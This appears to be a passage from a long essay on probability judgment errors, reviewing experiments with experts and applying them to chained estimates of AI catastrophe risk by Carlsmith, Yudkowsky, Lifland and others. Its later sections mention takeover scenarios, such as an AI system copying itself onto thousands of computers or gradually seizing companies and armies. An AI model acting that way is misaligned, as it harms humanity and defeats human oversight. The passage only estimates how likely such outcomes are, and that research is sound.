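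The averaging error may be less common among people who have just considered each part. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2014) found in *Naive Probability* that people were more likely to give answers consistent with multiplication if they had already estimated the probability of each event. Multiplying the probabilities on paper avoids the error, although the result can still be wrong if the probabilities are wrong.

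### Conclusions that rest on uncertain conclusions

A doctor who taps a patient's chest judges from the sound whether the lungs are congested, then judges from that what illness the patient has. Psychologists call this cascaded or multistage inference. Courts rely on it too, and *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, by Schum and Martin, studies how people weigh such evidence.

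Suppose there is a 70% chance that the lungs are congested, and the illness has a probability of 80% if they are and 10% if they aren't. The correct probability of the illness is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10%, or 59%. Someone who decides that the lungs are probably congested, and then reasons as if they certainly were, will say 80%.

This is the best-guess strategy, the subject of *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973). In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977) reviewed the early experiments and reported that people's conclusions in these tasks were consistently too extreme. Researchers traced this to the best-guess strategy.

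The error seems to grow with the number of stages. Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, gave 18 soldiers 24 problems about identifying an enemy division. Sometimes the soldiers had information about the division itself, and sometimes only about one of its battalions or companies, from which they had to infer the division. With more stages between the information and the division, their estimates were more extreme compared with the correct ones.

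Another of their experiments shows that the best-guess strategy can't be the only one people use. In it, 21 people drew conclusions from reports by sources of varying reliability. Their conclusions were generally too cautious, and were too extreme only when the source was least reliable. Their confidence started too low, but they didn't reduce it enough as reliability fell.

If people do use this strategy for a chain of steps, it can make their estimate too high or too low, depending on whether each step is more likely than not. With three steps that each have a 70% chance given the previous ones, the correct answer is 34%, but someone who treats the first two as settled will say 70%. If the first step has only a 40% chance, the best guess is that it won't happen, and the same person may dismiss the whole chain.

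### Supposing that an earlier step has happened

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps works only if people can judge each step on the assumption that the previous ones have happened. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, found that comparing the chance that both events happen with the chance that the first happens without the second fitted people's answers better than dividing the probability of both by the probability of the first. So people don't seem to use the division that the definition of conditional probability suggests. The two calculations are mathematically equivalent, but they give different results when someone's probabilities are inconsistent.

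*Naive Probability* proposes that people use a cruder method to judge how likely an event is if another one happens. They estimate the event's probability on its own, then move that number up or down slightly depending on whether the other event seems to help or hinder it. In an experiment, 43 people judged 12 pairs of future events, giving a probability for each event alone and for each one assuming the other. Small adjustments matched 63% of their answers and the value required by their other probabilities matched 41%, with some answers matching both.

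The average answers suggest that it made very little difference to suppose that an event happened. Other people had already judged whether the first event in each pair made the second more or less likely.

| Effect of the first event on the second | Second event alone | Second event, supposing the first |
|---|---|---|
| Makes it more likely | 43% | 39% |
| Makes it less likely | 35% | 30% |

The probabilities in the first row should have risen, but they fell almost as much as those in the second. Khemlani and colleagues suspect that the participants disagreed with the earlier group about some of the pairs, which would partly explain the unexpected fall. Still, if participants had readily taken the supposed event into account, the two rows should have differed more clearly.

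Many answers were also inconsistent, no matter how people thought the events were linked. Someone who gives the first event 60%, and the second 80% if the first happens, must give the second at least 48% overall, because both events happen 48% of the time. They must also give it no more than 88%, because the first event happens without the second 12% of the time. Participants broke limits of this kind in 24% of cases, and 42 of the 43 did so at least once.

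Adjusting too little for earlier steps distorts the product, as it did with the red balls drawn from a bag. If two steps each have a 50% chance on their own, but the second has a 90% chance once the first has happened, the correct product is 45%. Someone who raises the second step only to 60% will get 30%.

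## Studies of doctors, lawyers, traders and other experts

Researchers have tested experts in several professions and found much the same errors as in the laboratory experiments, most of which used students or other volunteers with little practice at judging such events. The experts made these errors even though they know more of the possibilities and sometimes learn how things turned out.

### Doctors

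In the abdominal pain study, both lists named gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy. Redelmeier and colleagues had told the doctors that their numbers should add up to 100%, so when the longer list raised the share of everything else from 50% to 69%, the combined share of these two illnesses had to fall. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%, which leaves a smaller drop for ectopic pregnancy, from about 19% to 15%. The gastroenteritis figures are very close to an equal share of each list (33% and 17%), although "none of the above" on the short list got well over an equal share.

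Another of the experiments concerned a 67-year-old retired farmer in hospital after a heart attack. Each of 52 expert doctors in Tel Aviv judged the probability of one of four outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
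| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

These four averages total 164%. The first three leave only 5% for living more than ten years, but the doctors who judged that outcome gave it 69%. With about 13 doctors per outcome, the total is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 134% to 194%), but even the low end is well above 100%. All four averages were also higher than the rates in the medical literature. This is one of the few comparisons with real patients in this research.

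Forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation, because doctors know that a patient might live for another ten years. The doctors also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to treat the question as a hint. People don't simply overestimate whatever a question asks about either, since the medical students' average probabilities that this patient would survive the hospital stay and would die during it added up to 99%.

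The wording of a list can affect treatment too. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. Half read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half read a list that also named four more serious conditions, such as bleeding around the brain. Of the students given the short list, 20% recommended a head scan, compared with 32% of those given the long one. The hint explanation is harder to rule out here, because a student could reasonably assume that whoever wrote the list thought those conditions were worth checking. The students gave no probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the longer list changed their estimates or just their sense of what a careful doctor would do.

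### People who plan searches

When someone goes missing in the wilderness, planners mark a search area on a map, divide it into segments and estimate the probability that the person is in each segment, as well as the probability that the person is outside the area. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, tested 32 men with experience of this work, whom he recruited at a search and rescue conference. They had planned an average of about 26 searches.

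Hill showed the participants a map and described a fictional deer hunter lost in Nova Scotia. They estimated the probabilities that he was inside and outside the search area. Half of them then judged five segments of the area one at a time, while the other half judged five ways he could have left it. Finally, they all estimated the original two probabilities again.

| What the planners judged in parts | First estimate of the whole | Sum of the five parts | Second estimate of the whole |
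|---|---|---|---|
| He is inside the area | 82% | 107% | 85% |
| He is outside the area | 19% | 72% | 22% |

The same people judged the whole and the parts, so the table separates two effects that many experiments mix together. Thinking about the parts raised the estimate of the whole by about 3 points, and only 11 of the 32 planners raised theirs. The parts added up to 25 points more than the whole in one group and over 50 points more in the other, and 25 of the 32 planners gave the parts a higher total than the whole. Hill cites a 2003 study by Cahan and colleagues in which 65% of doctors did the same with the possible causes of a patient's chest pain.

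If people misread their memories at a constant rate, splitting any event into five parts should add the same number of points. The excess was about twice as large for the ways out as for the segments, but each group had 16 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The 3-point shift can matter because planners use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, to revise their estimates after each unsuccessful search. By the end of the experiment, one group put the chance that the hunter was outside the search area at 14% and the other at 22%, although 3 of those 8 points already separated them at the start. Suppose teams now search the whole area, with an 80% chance of finding him if he is there, and don't find him. The 14% becomes 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.86 × 0.2), or 45%, while the 22% becomes 59%. The first group would then think he was probably still inside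 the area, while the second would think he had probably left. According to Hill, long delays in finding someone most often happen because the person has left the area and the planners have been slow to look beyond it.

The hunter was fictional, so we can't tell from the experiment which group's estimate was better. It does show that planners can be inconsistent within a few minutes of their first answers, even on a task their training covers.

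### Lawyers and traders

Lawyers often have to estimate a client's chance of winning before they advise on a settlement. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) reports six studies in which lawyers considered injury, child custody and competition cases. Three of the studies tested whether probabilities for two complementary outcomes add up to 100%, and whether separate probabilities for a larger set of outcomes add up to more. In two others, lawyers judged an outcome more likely when its description named the ways it could happen. This result is useful because it supports the part of support theory with the weakest evidence. Naming the ways may have raised the lawyers' estimates because some of the ways a lawsuit can end are easy to overlook.

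In the last study, lawyers were more likely to endorse rejecting a settlement offer when the ways to win were spelled out, and more likely to endorse accepting one when the ways to lose were. This effect could keep two sides from settling even when they agree on the facts. Suppose $100,000 is at stake, and each side's lawyer lists the ways their own client could win and estimates a 60% chance of winning. Ignoring legal costs, the plaintiff won't accept less than $60,000 and the defendant won't pay more than $40,000.

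In *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996) studied professional options traders, who price uncertain events for a living. The traders priced some bets with known probabilities and others that depended on future share prices. They priced the bets with known probabilities at their average payout, which would be $30 for a 30% chance of $100. Their prices for the share bets didn't follow this rule. Making a win possible, or making a possible win certain, changed the price more than just making an already possible win more likely.

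Subadditive probabilities can produce this pattern. Suppose a share will end the month in one of three price ranges, and a trader gives each range 40% when judging it alone. If complementary judgments add up to 100%, the trader gives any two ranges together 60%. A bet that pays $100 is then worth $40 to the trader if it covers one range, $60 if it covers two and $100 if it covers all three. The first range adds $40, the second $20 and the third $40. The trader would also pay $120 for three separate bets, one on each range, that are certain to return $100 in total.

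The bets with known probabilities help to rule out the traders' like or dislike of risk as the explanation, since it should have distorted those prices too. Fox and colleagues therefore attribute the pattern to the traders' judgments of how likely the share prices were. In a real market, anyone who priced bets this way would lose money to other traders, but this competition might correct market prices without making any one trader's judgments more consistent.

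### Intelligence analysts

Experts usually work from incomplete information, so it is hard to say what their probabilities should be. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami avoided this problem in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) by inventing a case in which the correct probabilities could be calculated. They told 50 British intelligence analysts the sizes of four tribes, two friendly and two hostile, and how common 12 characteristics were in each. The analysts then read about a detained man and judged the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

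Half of the analysts had just learned a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses and had to use it. Analysts using the method make a grid of hypotheses and evidence, rate how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. American and British intelligence agencies recommend the method. The other analysts could work however they liked.

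| Result | Free to choose a method | Competing Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the four tribes | 154% | 177% |
| Total for "friendly" and "hostile" | 98% | 95% |
| Average error per tribe | 21 points | 26 points |

The analysts judged the probabilities of all four tribes and, on the same page, whether the man was friendly or hostile. Their probabilities for friendly and hostile added up to about 100%, but those for the four tribes added up to far more. Using the method didn't help and may have made things worse, although the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The method did make the analysts much better at recognising which facts were useful. Perhaps checking every fact against every tribe gave them some evidence for each one, much as extra facts about Greg raised the total probability for his four possible majors.

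The correct probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, assuming that the characteristics were unrelated to one another within each tribe. Mandel and colleagues used these to calculate how much of the analysts' error came from giving numbers that were too high overall. The share was half among those who chose their own approach and 73% among those who used the method. Random numbers between 0% and 100% would have been wrong by 33 points on average, so the analysts did better than chance. They were relatively inexperienced, having worked as analysts for 14 months on average, and were about to start, or had just completed, a training course.

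### Political experts and scenarios

Organisations sometimes pay consultants to help them imagine a wider range of futures, on the theory that people are too sure of the future they already expect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this with experts on the possible break-up of Canada and on the Japanese economy. Econlib (2006), an economics website, summarises the results from his book. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. After they thought through detailed scenarios, the average total for Canada was 158%.

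The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than the total of 158%, which is wrong whatever happened to Canada. With only two topics, accuracy depends a lot on how each one turned out, and if Canada had broken up, the same exercise might have looked like a success.

Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are more willing to change their minds. Foxes usually forecast better, but here the foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss odd scenarios, which protected them from taking too many seriously.

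Experts show a similar effect when they think about the past. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked professional observers of world politics how history might have gone differently. The more effort the experts put into exploring alternatives, the greater the risk that they would give too much probability to too many of them. In a talk published by Edge, Tetlock argues that the exercise is still worthwhile because it reminds people how uncertain they were before they knew the outcome.

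### Knowledge, feedback and training

Specialists may be more prone to this error because they can think of a plausible story for every outcome. Hill's results weakly support this. Eight of the 16 more experienced planners raised their estimate of the whole after considering its parts, compared with three of the 16 less experienced ones, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The more experienced planners were also no less subadditive than the others.

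Other studies found that knowledge helps. Garage mechanics noticed more of what was missing from a fault tree than other people did, and Fox and Clemen found less partition dependence among people who knew the subject. The two sets of findings may be compatible, because both of these tasks involved dividing a fixed total. When people judge each possibility separately, those who know more can find reasons to believe all of them. This is only a guess, since none of these studies gave the same experts both kinds of task.

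It is also hard to say whether experts are better than students overall, because the studies asked them such different questions. The probabilities that doctors and analysts gave to four possibilities added up to between 154% and 177%, which is within the range of 142% to 218% for people at Stanford judging four college majors. This shows only that experts make large errors too.

Regular feedback ought to reduce subadditivity by improving calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. If exactly one of four outcomes must happen, the outcomes come true 25% of the time on average. A well-calibrated person's probabilities for them must therefore also average 25%, so they can't be subadditive on average. The Tel Aviv doctors' probabilities averaged 41%.

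*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists weather forecasters, professional bridge players and racecourse bookmakers among the experts who are well calibrated in their fields. All of them get quick, clear feedback on many similar cases. A doctor who estimates ten-year survival has to wait ten years to learn the outcome, and few search planners see hundreds of cases. Even with feedback, good calibration on one type of question may not carry over to another. A daily rain forecast has only two possible outcomes, and the probabilities people give to two outcomes usually add up to about 100% anyway.

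Training might be a quicker remedy. Mandel and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which intelligence analysts' probabilities for two complementary possibilities added up to well under 100%, and teaching them to work through such problems with tree diagrams improved their answers. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament Tetlock helped run, some participants learned to develop scenarios. Collins explains in *Better forecasting* that their training took less than an hour a year and included the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. In a class transcript published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that about an hour of training had improved forecasts by roughly 10%. That figure measures accuracy, and the training covered several other skills, so we can't tell from it whether participants became less subadditive.

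More consistent people seem to forecast better. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superforecasters*, developed a questionnaire that measures consistency to find good forecasters. Mellers and colleagues tested people already known to forecast well, the "superforecasters" who placed in the top 2% of participants in tournaments like Tetlock's. One problem asked for the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, given how common the disease is and how often the test is wrong. Among superforecasters, 40% answered correctly, compared with 18% of regular forecasters and 11% of students. Superforecasters also did best on four similar problems, but their wrong answers were usually no closer to correct than other people's.

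The superforecasters had worked in elite teams, while the regular forecasters had worked alone and without training, so talent may not be the only reason for the gap. None of the problems asked people to judge both an event and its parts. Superforecasters may well be less subadditive than other people, but avoiding subadditivity takes a different skill from solving these problems. The mammogram problem supplies all the numbers and can be solved with a formula, whereas people asked about a single outcome have no reason to work out what they would say about the others.

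## What the findings predict for a chain of premises about AI

In the experiments described so far, people judged causes of death, college majors, coloured marbles and a lost hunter, but not a chain of premises about AI. The predictions below are inferences from those findings to arguments like Carlsmith's. Nobody has confirmed them for AI, and some of them conflict with each other.

### Routes to a catastrophe and exits from it

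In support theory, a judged probability is one side's share of the total support. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a support of 2 and avoiding one has a support of 8, so someone asked directly would answer 20%. Listing routes to catastrophe, such as a system that copies itself onto thousands of computers, might double the support for catastrophe to 4 and raise the answer to 4/12, or 33%. If the list instead covered ways to avoid catastrophe, such as an early accident that frightens governments into a ban, the support for avoiding it might double to 16, and the answer would fall to 2/18, or 11%.

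Doubling is a high estimate for a single question, because naming examples within a question usually changed judgments by much less. Judging possibilities separately had a larger effect, and a chain of premises requires separate judgments. Each premise that could be false is a way for the argument to fail, and the person has to give each of these its own probability.

Suppose a catastrophe needs three premises to hold. There are four possible outcomes: the chain fails at the first, second or third premise, or the catastrophe happens. Suppose each outcome has a support of 2 when considered separately, and half that when grouped into a residual. Someone asked directly about the catastrophe compares its support of 2 with 3 for the other outcomes combined, which gives 40%. In the chain, failure at the first premise also gets 40%, leaving 60% for the premise holding. Failure at the second premise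 then has a support of 2 against half of 4 for the two remaining outcomes, so it gets 50%. Failure at the third premise also gets 50%, because the catastrophe is the only alternative. The probability of all three premises holding is therefore 60% × 50% × 50%, or 15%. Without the discount, both methods would give 25%.

This prediction assumes that people think of "the premise holds" as a vague collection of everything that could happen next. Someone who finds the premise more vivid than its failure could make the opposite mistake. The text around a premise also matters. Carlsmith gives his fourth premise a 35% chance of failing because earlier accidents may prompt a response, the systems may have limited abilities, and companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But he also describes careless developers and weak international cooperation, so his readers see reasons on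 both sides.

### Equal shares and errors in each premise

Someone with no evidence would give 50% to a single yes-or-no question about catastrophe. If the question were split into a chain of six yes-or-no steps, each given 50%, multiplying them would put catastrophe at 1.6%. If the same person instead saw seven possible outcomes, one for each step where the chain could fail and one for catastrophe, an equal split would give catastrophe 1/7, or 14%.

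People who do have evidence should also be pulled toward 50%, but less strongly. Suppose the evidence alone would lead someone to 10%, and the ignorance prior has a weight of 0.2 in every judgment. Their direct estimate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%, or 18%, which is too high. If the claim is split into six equally likely premises, each should get 68% for the product to be 10%. The prior lowers each estimate to about 65%, which makes the product about 7%, which is too low.

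The noise model's formula, (1 − 2d)p + d, pulls yes-or-no judgments towards 50% in the same way. With an error rate d of 5%, a premise that should get 90% gets 86%, and the product of six such premises is 40% instead of 53%. A premise that should get 30% gets 32%, and the product of six is 0.11% instead of 0.07%. Avoiding extreme numbers can therefore make a product too high as well as too low.

### Strange scenarios

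Descriptions of AI catastrophe often include unfamiliar weapons. For example, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions machines whose waste heat cooks the Earth. The experiments with atypical examples suggest that people would give a lower probability to human disempowerment "by machines that overheat the planet, or in some other way" than to human disempowerment with no method named. The example would draw their attention away from routes they find more believable, such as AI systems gradually taking over companies and armies.

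The prediction applies to a single judgment of the whole event. If people judged ten strange scenarios separately and added up their answers, the total would probably be too high, because they would give even the strangest scenario a percentage point or two.

### Supposing that the earlier premises hold

If the premises of a chain support one another, someone who raises the probabilities of later premises too little to account for the earlier ones will get a product that is too low, and the proportional shortfall grows with the length of the chain. Suppose each of six premises has a 50% chance on its own, but each one after the first has an 80% chance if all the earlier ones are true. The correct product is about 16%. Someone who raises the later premises only to 60% gets about 4%.

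One premise can also make another less likely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is a ten-step argument about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here meaning AI that could do a large share of the world's work. It assumes that a world on track for such AI would face higher risks of war, restrictive regulation and engineered pandemics. Someone who ignored these higher risks would give the later steps too high a probability.

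### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who is among the best-known believers in a catastrophe, argued that people should avoid this kind of reasoning altogether. He described a "Multiple-Stage Fallacy", in which someone lists the stages an outcome must pass through, gives each a probability, multiplies them and ends up with a small number. He identified three problems:

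1. People multiply probabilities that don't assume the earlier stages succeeded. Even those who know the rule don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen.
2. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome that skip some of the stages.
3. They avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more.

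His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the charge, lists Silver's six stages: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. At 50% each, the two remaining stages would have implied a 25% chance.

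Trump's victory doesn't by itself show that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, although it probably exaggerates the mistake. The traders knew how Trump had passed the first four stages and which rivals were left, while Silver's figure had to cover narrow escapes as well as easy wins. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses Silver's admissions that he had built no real statistical model and that 10% to 12% would have been a better starting point. Six stages at 69% each, instead of 50%, would have produced 11%. Silver revised his forecast slowly, and Morris (2016) reports that he still gave Trump only 12% or 13% in January.

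The psychological evidence supports the first of Yudkowsky's three problems quite well. People adjust their probabilities too little when they suppose that something has happened, and a candidate's successes in a primary race should make further success more likely. When each premise in a chain makes the next more likely in this way, the product of the estimated probabilities will be too low. The experiments don't justify the same conclusion for a chain whose premises make one another less likely.

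The second problem is logical. If an outcome can happen without all the listed stages, the product of their probabilities is only a lower bound on the outcome's probability. Yudkowsky thought this hadn't played a critical role in Silver's forecast, but Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never needed the sixth stage. In the fault-tree experiments, people gave too little weight to whatever a diagram left out, and they presumably do the same with routes that a chain leaves out.

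The third problem is that a pull towards 50% can explain Silver's forecast only if the evidence justified higher probabilities for the stages than he gave. His 2% is what someone would get, after rounding, by giving each of the six stages a 50% chance. That looks more like the ignorance prior than like small errors in careful judgments.

Yudkowsky's third point is stronger for long chains. With enough steps, each one should be assigned a probability well above one half. The table shows the noise model's predictions for two events split into equally likely steps, with d at 5%.

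| Number of steps | Average result when the error-free answer is 50% | Average result when the error-free answer is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 38% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 28% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 15% | 0.4% |

For the unlikely event, using six steps gives an answer closer to the right one than asking directly does. With 24 steps, both results are much too low.

### The argument about cryonics

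Yudkowsky's other example came from a dispute about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger, was deciding whether to pay about $300 a year for it. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), he reported that people guessed at the odds without giving reasons, and that their guesses ranged from 1 in 2 to less than 1 in a million. He broke the question into steps to find where they disagreed.

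In 2012 Kaufman asked a group of friends on a bus journey about 24 ways cryonics could fail, and published the results as *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*. For each failure, they estimated how likely it was to prevent revival, assuming that nothing earlier on the list had done so. The most hopeful person's answers implied a 65% chance of success, and Kaufman's own implied 1 in 1,500.

In the comments, Yudkowsky called the list a "bias-manipulating" trick. He argued that dividing failure into ever smaller categories raises its total probability, and that he could make success look almost certain by lumping the failures together and listing ways to succeed. This is the same manipulation as doubling one side's support. Another commenter replied that unpacking also counteracts people's habit of underestimating how much can go wrong with a plan, and that unpacking both sides would be better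 than unpacking neither.

One participant in the discussion asked whether the fault-tree experiment with garage mechanics showed a "one-way ratchet", meaning that seeing fewer ways to fail always makes people too optimistic. Others doubted it because nobody knew how much detail would have made the mechanics accurate.

The writer Gwern Branwen suspected that whether splitting a claim raises or lowers its total probability depends on the kind of split. If people refuse to give any step more than 99%, a hundred steps will bring the total below 37%. If they refuse to give any independent route less than 1%, a hundred routes will bring the total above 63%. Since anyone can ask about either success or failure, an author can usually choose the list that favours their preferred answer.

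A reply to Branwen argued that many people average the probabilities of the steps in a chain instead of multiplying them, and the experiments on conjunctions support this. A description that dwells on the most probable steps can therefore make success seem more likely. An author who wants success to seem unlikely would do better to ask for the probability that each step fails. Kaufman's questions had that form, so the fault-tree result applies to them fairly directly. Its bearing on a list of steps towards success is less clear.

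The list's length alone doesn't seem to explain the bus results, because everyone answered the same 24 questions. Kaufman put the probability that current freezing methods fail to preserve what matters at 95%, while the most hopeful person put it at 0%. Without that question, Kaufman's overall estimate would have been about 1 in 75 instead of 1 in 1,500.

Kaufman defended himself in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). His probabilities had been conditional from the start, though he had said so in a footnote. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that running a simulated person would cost too much, because a civilisation that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. He also knew of no other route to revival that was likely enough to matter.

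He did concede that his first version had mistakenly included several categories for "other" problems, which together implied a 75% chance of failing for reasons he hadn't named. Four such categories at 29% each would be enough to produce that total. Few people would give 75% to a single question about unnamed problems, so this shows how separate residuals can inflate a total.

He agreed that it is very hard to imagine having seen all the earlier steps succeed. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how large the adjustment might need to be. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person's freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make many of the later failures less likely. Someone working through the list would have to notice this and revise nearly every remaining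 answer.

### Why the arithmetic can be right and the answer wrong

Another commenter complained that the name "Multiple-Stage Fallacy" blurs the difference between breaking an event into stages and making mistakes about the stages. The chain rule is a theorem, so if the product misestimates the probability that all the premises hold, at least one of the probabilities in it is wrong. If the outcome can happen in some other way, the product may be a correct answer to the narrower question of whether all the premises hold.

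Carlsmith accepts that all three problems could affect his own estimate. He still defends decomposition because shorter arguments can hide necessary conditions. He adds that finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some outcomes do depend on many conditions. The experiments with pairs of marbles support him, because people's direct estimates of a conjunction's probability were much too high.

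He also agrees that his product is a lower bound. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without strong incentives, for instance, or release them by accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) deals with such cases by writing the total as a sum. If E is an existential outcome and C is a specified AI catastrophe, then:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E without C)

The second term includes outcomes such as a gradual, permanent loss of human control with no single catastrophe. Carlsmith allows a percentage point or two for power-seeking outside his premises. That may be reasonable, but the fault-tree results are a reason to check it.

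Much longer chains have drawn the same criticism. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* reaches 0.4% by multiplying ten probabilities, the lowest of which is a 16% chance that AI becomes cheap enough to run. The paper tests whether its own framework is a "trick" by applying it to 2100. With more time for research and construction, the probabilities rise and the product becomes 41%, which suggests that the first answer is so low because of the deadline, not the method.

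The test shows that a long chain can produce a large number when its author believes the premises. It can't show that the probabilities for 2043 are right, because the same people chose both sets and could see the totals. They also give a 90% chance that no pandemic causes a serious delay, partly because they find it hard to feel almost certain, which is the kind of reluctance Yudkowsky warned about. But the estimate would be small even without this reluctance, since raising all five premises about wars, regulation and other disruptions to 100% would lift the product only from 0.4% to about 1.1%.

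*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which models the harm AI could cause, contains two estimates of how often an attack on a computer network would succeed from start to finish. Multiplying the chances of success at each phase gives 8.4%, while evidence about AI at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gives 60%. The paper treats this sevenfold difference as an unsolved problem and uses the 60% figure in its totals.

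Weak conditioning could produce such a gap, since an attacker skilled enough for the early phases probably has the skills for the later ones. Another possible explanation is that the phase probabilities, which come from a 2025 source, are out of date for a more capable model. A network attack is also a much more familiar kind of event than the disempowerment of humanity.

### Avoiding catastrophe or reaching safety

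Eli Lifland, the forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thinks its premises lead readers to judge how likely one system, or group of systems, is to disempower humanity. He would rather ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody will ever release such a system. He compares this to a board game, where good players think about which positions would let them win.

Lifland suspects that Carlsmith's framing makes people forget how many developers there could be. Suppose twenty developers could each release a dangerous system, and each has an independent 3% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 46%, but someone who pictures a single developer may think of 3%. Bar-Hillel's participants made this kind of mistake when they bet on marbles.

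Lifland adds that if safety is hard to reach, some of Carlsmith's premises may deserve very high probabilities, which people hesitate to give because they sound overconfident. Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises ranged from 65% to 95% and multiplied to 30%. Carlsmith replied that asking about the best outcomes would bring in too many other questions, including deliberate misuse and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether the world can reach a state where nobody releases dangerous systems.

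A chain of steps towards safety can also give a misleading probability. Harms imagines someone asking whether humanity will survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. If 99% feels like a modest answer for each year, the product is a 37% chance of survival and a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Branwen's arithmetic about cryonics also used a hundred steps at 99%, but there the result made a hoped-for outcome look unlikely. Lifland's framing would correct an estimate of risk that is too low, but with enough steps it would overcorrect.

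### A five-stage estimate

Harms's example comes from a dispute with a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. The review gave probabilities to five ways of escaping that fate, each assuming that the earlier ones had failed:

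- nobody ever builds superintelligent agents: 10%
- ordinary training makes them safe enough: 70%
- more sophisticated methods make them safe: 70%
- a near miss leads people to shut them down: 60%
- they are unable to defeat humanity: 20%

The chance that all five fail is 90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80%, or 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said he had conditioned on the earlier failures, and that people can also go wrong by forgetting to multiply. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who passed the first three stages would very likely pass the rest.

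Harms thinks the estimate has all three of the problems Yudkowsky describes. He objects especially to the blogger's use of an "outside view" on each step, meaning general uncertainty about controversial claims. Someone who has supposed that two attempts to make AI safe have failed is imagining a particular kind of world, and general uncertainty is a poor guide to what happens next in it.

The third item on the blogger's list illustrates the problem. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, that is evidence the task is hard, so better methods should be less likely to work. The blogger may already have allowed for this. If he didn't, and he should have put the chance of those methods failing at 60% instead of 30%, the total would double to 5.2%.

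The second problem is that the chain doesn't cover every risk from AI. The blogger gave the whole chain a probability of 2.6%, but he separately gave 8% to people misusing AI to cause a disaster. Harms also mentions gradual loss of control and a single hostile system among many safe ones. Readers who took 2.6% as the total risk from AI would therefore put that risk far lower than the blogger does.

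The third problem probably matters less here. Three of the five probabilities being multiplied are below one half, so a tendency to avoid extreme values would have raised them.

### What decides the direction

The noise model allows a rough check on all four AI estimates. If a person's stated probability is what they would give on average, the error-free probability is (stated probability − d) / (1 − 2d). The table applies this formula to every premise, again with d at 5%.

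| Estimate | Product of the stated probabilities | Product with the noise removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, six premises | 30% | 39% |
| Carlsmith, six premises | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Bentham's Bulldog, five stages | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, ten steps | 0.40% | 0.38% |

The correction raises two of the estimates and lowers the other two. It is largest for Lifland, whose probabilities are all above one half, although he is the least sceptical of the four. With d at 5%, the highest possible average judgment is 95%, which is the probability Carlsmith gave his last premise. If d is the same for every premise, the noise in his numbers therefore can't be much greater than this.

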